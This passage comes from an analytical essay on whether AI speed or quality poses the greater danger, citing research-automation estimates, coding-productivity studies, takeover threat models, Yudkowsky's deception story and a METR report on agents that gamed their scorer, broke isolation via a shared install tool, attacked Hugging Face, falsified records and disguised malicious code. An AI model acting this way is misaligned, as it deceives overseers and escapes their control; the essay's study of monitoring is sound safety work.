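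The formula also assumes that a fast thinker does the same project in the same way. A person would hardly spend three years planning to save one day in the laboratory. But at a thousand times human speed, one day gives a mind nearly three years of thinking time, so even long planning is worthwhile if it shortens the wait. If planning halved the experimental work in the 100-day project, the gain would double from 2.5 to 5. A fast mind could also choose problems with a high *p*.

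The formula can also overestimate the gain from speed. Researchers often think about one experiment while waiting for another to finish, and speeding up thought that already fits into the waiting time does not shorten the project.

### More years or more colleagues

Hiring more people can speed up research, but it doesn't help when each step can't start until the one before it is finished. If a project has fifty such steps and each takes a researcher a week of thought, it takes about a year however many researchers work on it. One researcher who thinks fifty times faster would finish it in a week.

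In 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland used this difference in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* to ask how much AI research would speed up once AIs did all of it. They compared three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing, about ten million years of work by one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The last row of the table follows from the others.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
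|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | none above today's median | today's mixture | all world-class |
| Chip-years per year of one person's work | 650,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company that runs 200,000 AI researchers for a year, each as good as the best human and fifty times faster. Most people would expect SlowCorp, which has only a week and less talent than NormalCorp, to get very little done. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp, which has a year, could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of that time. He argues that if losing so much time and talent would slow a company down at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about twenty times faster than NormalCorp.

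He values the extra years far more than the extra people. Because people in large teams get in each other's way, he assumes that multiplying NormalCorp's staff by fifty multiplies its effective labour by only 50⁰·³, or about three. If the same rule held indefinitely, a company would need about 460,000 times as many people to gain as much as it would from staff who worked fifty times faster. The exponent of 0.3 is a deliberately cautious assumption, not a measurement, but it shows why a faster workforce could differ so much from a larger one.

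The factor of fifty includes a factor of three because AIs can work round the clock, and some allowance for sharing information better and handing easy jobs to smaller models. That leaves at most a factor of seventeen for thinking faster.

The comparison may not be symmetrical. In Hutter's terms, SlowCorp is a company whose surroundings have sped up. Its staff have enormous computing power for each hour they work, and everything they order seems to arrive fifty times sooner. AutomatedCorp has only one chip-year for each year of a researcher's work, so its researchers might spend most of their fifty years waiting for computers. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a similar worry using the example of a wheat field, where removing most of the water ruins the harvest but adding a hundred times more hardly improves it.

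Greenblatt doubts that this matters much for AI, because research has continued through a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing since 2012. He also imagines aliens fifty times slower than us, who could make the same argument against the value of reaching our speed. Unless present human speed is special, we should expect another fiftyfold speedup to help us about as much as theirs would help them. This is a fair challenge to the view that extra speed would be useless, but it isn't experimental evidence. If speed were AutomatedCorp's only advantage, thought would have to make up about 97% of the work for the formula to give a twentyfold gain.

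### Programmers with fast tools

Current models already write much faster than people. A model that produces 50 tokens a second writes about 2,250 words a minute, more than fifty times as many as the 40 a person might type. But this ratio is not *s*, because a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a question that an expert answers after a moment's thought, and other questions may take the expert a week.

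Programming provides the best evidence so far of what happens when one stage of intellectual work becomes much faster. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows how much each kind of output grew in total after developers adopted automatic completion, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone.

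| Output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The effect is much smaller for releases than for writing code. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports a 180% rise in coding activity but only a 30% rise in releases. The first figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood notes that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases, because such agents can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, so the fairer comparison is 2.4 times the commits for 1.3 times the releases.

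Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. People still have to review the changes, test the product and decide when it is ready. From their figures they estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. At an elasticity of zero the two would be like left and right shoes, and extra code would be worthless without extra human effort. At 0.25 it is worth a little. As an illustration, take a single stage to which code and human effort contribute equally. If the amount of code rises by a factor of *x* and human effort stays the same, output rises by a factor of

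(½*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

But another possible explanation for the figures is that the extra code was worse. Seventeen times as many lines may include many that a careful programmer would have left out. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from how much people used the resulting apps. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a growing share never attracted even a modest number of users. The apps may have been poor or hard to find, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

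The other recent study followed a single company as a bottleneck formed. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined the work of 802 developers before and after that instruction. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase.

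Human review did not keep up. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, as AI reviewers took over much of the work. Since the total had tripled, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

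According to the formula, slow reviewing should have limited the company's gain. The company avoided part of that limit by no longer requiring human review. The share of changes that engineers had to reverse stayed about the same, so the company found no sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain years later. A fast mind's gain may therefore depend on how much unchecked work other people are willing to accept.

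Programmers disagree about how much humans should be involved in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human deliberation as the bottleneck and another that wants people involved and accountable at every step. The company StrongDM has instructed its AI agents that humans must not review code.

Neither study isolates the effect of speed. He and colleagues did not assign AI tools at random; developers chose when to start using them and how heavily. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The models also improved during the study, so some of the gain may have come from better rather than faster programming. The researchers tried to measure this by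 looking for a jump in output after each of three major model releases, but the same test found an equally large jump in August 2025, when there had been no release.

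## Does the danger depend on whether the advantage is speed or quality?

The company whose AI tools outpaced its reviewers could have slowed the tools down at any time, but people in a conflict with an AI might not be able to do that. Aaronson conjectures that a person could understand any AI that ran slowly enough, but this doesn't help if nobody can slow it down. People can replay a recording of its reasoning at any pace, while the AI keeps running at full speed. So an AI might defeat people even if they could understand all of its thoughts given enough time.

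### When the slower side cannot pause

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, quotes Bostrom's description of how the world would look to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours. If a friend dropped a teacup, the mind could watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, so it would actually seem to last about an hour and a quarter.) An operator who took ten minutes to decide whether to switch such a mind off would give it about ten weeks to think, and a committee that took three days would give it 82 years.

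A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination, according to a definition that readers of Bostrom's book discussed under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Whether anyone could gain one depends partly on the *takeoff*, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the same reading group, says Bostrom distinguishes slow takeoffs (decades or centuries) from moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes to days). *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the next chapter, quotes his view that the leading project might gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

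The speed of a takeoff is how quickly an AI improves, not how quickly it thinks, but both can add to its advantage. An AI that thinks at 10,000 times human speed could do the equivalent of 2,500 years of human thinking during a three-month lead over its nearest rival.

In a discussion of decisive advantages, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very rapid change in capability could give a project such an advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant had argued that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the world, because it could steal resources or dominate a small but crucial part of the economy, such as the armed forces. Christiano replied that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times more productive,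 and that stealing would work only if the project was better at theft than the rest of the world. His comparison with the militaries shows that a large speed-up for one small group isn't necessarily decisive. But it compares only output, and in a sudden crisis the time available to prepare might matter more.

### Three days against half a billion years

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known depiction of such a contest. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. The stars begin to flicker, sending one binary digit per second. After six weeks, the first four million or so digits turn out to encode a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years. From the first few, physicists work out the basic laws of the world they show, and people eventually conclude that their own universe is a simulation on a computer in that world.

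The aliens who run the simulation are not very bright. They spend ages trying to teach the people inside it the word for "rock", and a million years pass before they explain how to signal back. By then the people have planned what to do. The people pretend to be stupid, persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet, and trick one alien into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. The conversation lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people.

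Those figures imply a speed-up of about 60 billion, far more than the 10,000 or one million in Bostrom's examples. The people spend about a century on the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, while a twentieth of a second passes for the aliens.

The story does not show that speed alone would be enough, because Yudkowsky made the people both smarter and faster-thinking than the aliens, as he states in the last line. He also told it mainly to make a different point, that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. But the people probably did not need their extra intelligence. They guess that the aliens needed tens of thousands of years of science to build a technological civilisation, and minds no brighter than the aliens would have had thousands of times as long to prepare.

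The people also need a good deal of luck. The aliens never become suspicious, they provide an internet connection, and the people stick to one plan for half a billion years. The aliens could presumably have switched the simulation off at any time. So as long as the slower side controls the hardware and has some reason to act, it can pause the faster side. Greater speed makes it more likely that the slower side will discover that reason too late.

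### Borrowing the AI's hardware

Deutsch thinks people need not remain slower than machines. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in full in a reader's comment on Häggström's *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), he writes that there can be no superhuman mind, only more automation, which will let the existing kind of human thinking go faster and use more working memory. He expects steadily better connections between people and computers, ending in add-ons for the brain.

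If that happened in time, it would remedy a gap in speed. But the methods that *Superintelligence 6* lists for improving human minds look slow. Better health and diet have steeply diminishing returns, and genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up. An AI project, by contrast, may be able to expand greatly by buying more computers. If people obtained the same hardware one year after an AI began to run 1,000 times faster than they did, the AI would already have had a thousand years of thought. Equal speed would stop its lead from growing, but people would still have to catch up on what it had learned.

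Whole brain emulation would be the most direct way to put people on the AI's hardware. But probably only a few people would be emulated at first, and everyone else would have to deal with fast humans as well as fast AIs.

A chess match gives a small example of a person using a machine to try to keep up with a stronger one. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post described how the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program called Rybka, lost to the newer Stockfish 5 by 3½ points to ½. The commenter gave Rybka's rating as about 3,050 and Stockfish's as 3,290. At that rating gap, the weaker side should score about 0.8 points in four games, so the team did no better than Rybka might have done alone. Four games are too few to settle anything, but the result fits the worry that people who use a machine's help gain little if their opponent has a better machine.

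### A thousand extra people

In the same discussion under Häggström's post, an anonymous commenter shared another reassuring claim from the blog of Elliot Temple, who writes about philosophy and draws on Deutsch and Karl Popper. According to Temple, an AI with a processor 1,000 times as powerful as a human brain would be "very roughly as good as having 1000 people work on something". He thinks it would not dramatically outthink us, because it would be a universal creator of knowledge like us.

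Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, responded to the idea of universality rather than the figure of 1,000. In his book *Here Be Dragons*, he had argued that even if Deutsch is right about people's potential, they have plenty of shortcomings now, and that AIs with much greater military power would be unequal to us in at least one important sense. In the comments he added that if being a universal explainer protected people from an army of robots, it should also protect him from losing to Magnus Carlsen at chess.

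The commenter objected that Deutsch had never claimed people were safe from robots. That is fair, since Deutsch's passage is mostly about which ideas people can understand. But it also means his view is less reassuring than it first seems. Häggström would still lose at chess even though he can understand any move once someone explains it.

Temple's estimate is reasonable if the work divides perfectly and the extra computing power provides only more thinking of the same kind. A processor that can run 1,000 human-level minds at normal speed could instead run one mind 1,000 times faster, and either way it does a thousand years of thinking per year. But if an opponent takes a day to respond to each move, the 1,000 minds have one day to prepare their next move, while the fast mind has nearly three years of thinking time.

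A thousand people may not be harmless either. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spaniards owed much of their success to European diseases and to the many local people who joined them because they expected to benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI might find allies too, and that its takeover could look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. The Spaniards also had better weapons, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of numbers or coordination, but their victories can be explained without supposing that they were more intelligent than the people they conquered.

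Copies of an AI might also work together better than a thousand strangers. *Superintelligence 5* notes that developers could make as many copies of a digital mind as they liked, that the copies could have closely matching goals, and that some kinds could share memories. Whether this is reassuring depends on what those goals are. If Deutsch and Temple are right, people could understand whatever the copies think, but the copies might still want different things from people.

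### Seventy thousand messages

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, including those that joined the attack. METR describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were trying to trick the system that scored their test, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked.

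Nearly all the agents were copies of two models, and about 95% were copies of the same one. Together they reached goals that none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that might ruin their own results but would inform the rest. The group was not especially wise, since it put enormous effort into getting past a check that the agents believed was part of the scoring but that OpenAI had never used. A fast, coordinated group can evidently do harm even when no member is smarter than the others and the group is badly mistaken.

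In about five days, the agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, reading them would take one person about seven months of full-time work, or thirty people about a week. METR also had about 1,300 much longer records of the agents' reasoning and actions, often many millions of tokens each. If these averaged only one million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty years of full-time work to read them.

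METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents read fast enough, and the investigators say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in that time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR accepts a full investigation of such an incident could still take weeks or months.

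However, the AI readers had poor judgement. They missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of records. They wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard for people to check and often left out or buried the most important findings. In one case, an agent had described a malicious code change as if it were innocent, and the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader thought the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents had approved it. METR believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

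Stephen Omohundro proposed in 2007 that AIs should monitor other AIs, since people would be too slow. METR's experience supports his point about speed, but it also shows a problem with his plan, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had themselves taken part in the attack. METR found no case of its AI readers lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

### Reading everything and missing what matters

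If an AI is only faster than people, then people mostly need time to check what it does. They can make it wait for approval before it acts, keep a record of its reasoning, and read a random sample of the record. The delay works only if the AI also stops planning while it waits, because otherwise it gets further ahead.

Sampling can save a lot of reading. If 1% of 70,000 messages reveal a plan, someone who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and reading 300 takes five hours at a minute per message. Sampling works badly when the revealing messages are rare. If only one message reveals the plan, reading 1,000 at random gives a 1.4% chance of finding it.

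The record also has to be accurate. METR estimates that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it examined, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. To check how complete the records were, it picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

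All of this assumes that readers recognise a revealing message when they see one. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance that reading 300 messages will expose the plan in the first example falls from 95% to 26%. They could make up for this by reading ten times as many, provided their mistakes are independent. But if the plan depends on an idea they cannot grasp, every revealing message will look innocent, and reading all 70,000 will not help.

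Slowing the AI down would not remove the danger that comes from a gap in quality. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post imagined a grandmaster playing a chess program at one move per year. The grandmaster would have a year to study each move, but the commenter still expected the program to win. A weaker player could confirm that every move was legal without seeing the attack that the moves were setting up.

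People needed a lot of context to interpret the agent messages that METR studied, while agents often seemed to immediately understand messages that looked too brief to make sense. METR suggests that the agents shared a background because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, the difficulty may have little to do with quality, and people could presumably learn that background with enough study. But an investigator who is stuck on a message may be unable to tell whether more study would help.

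If the AI's advantage were in quality, people would have to rely more on safeguards that work even when nobody understands its reasoning. They could test its results where a reliable test exists and limit what it can access. Those limits only help if they hold, and in July the agents got around theirs by leaving messages in an internal tool that they all used to install software. Nobody had designed the tool to keep its users apart.
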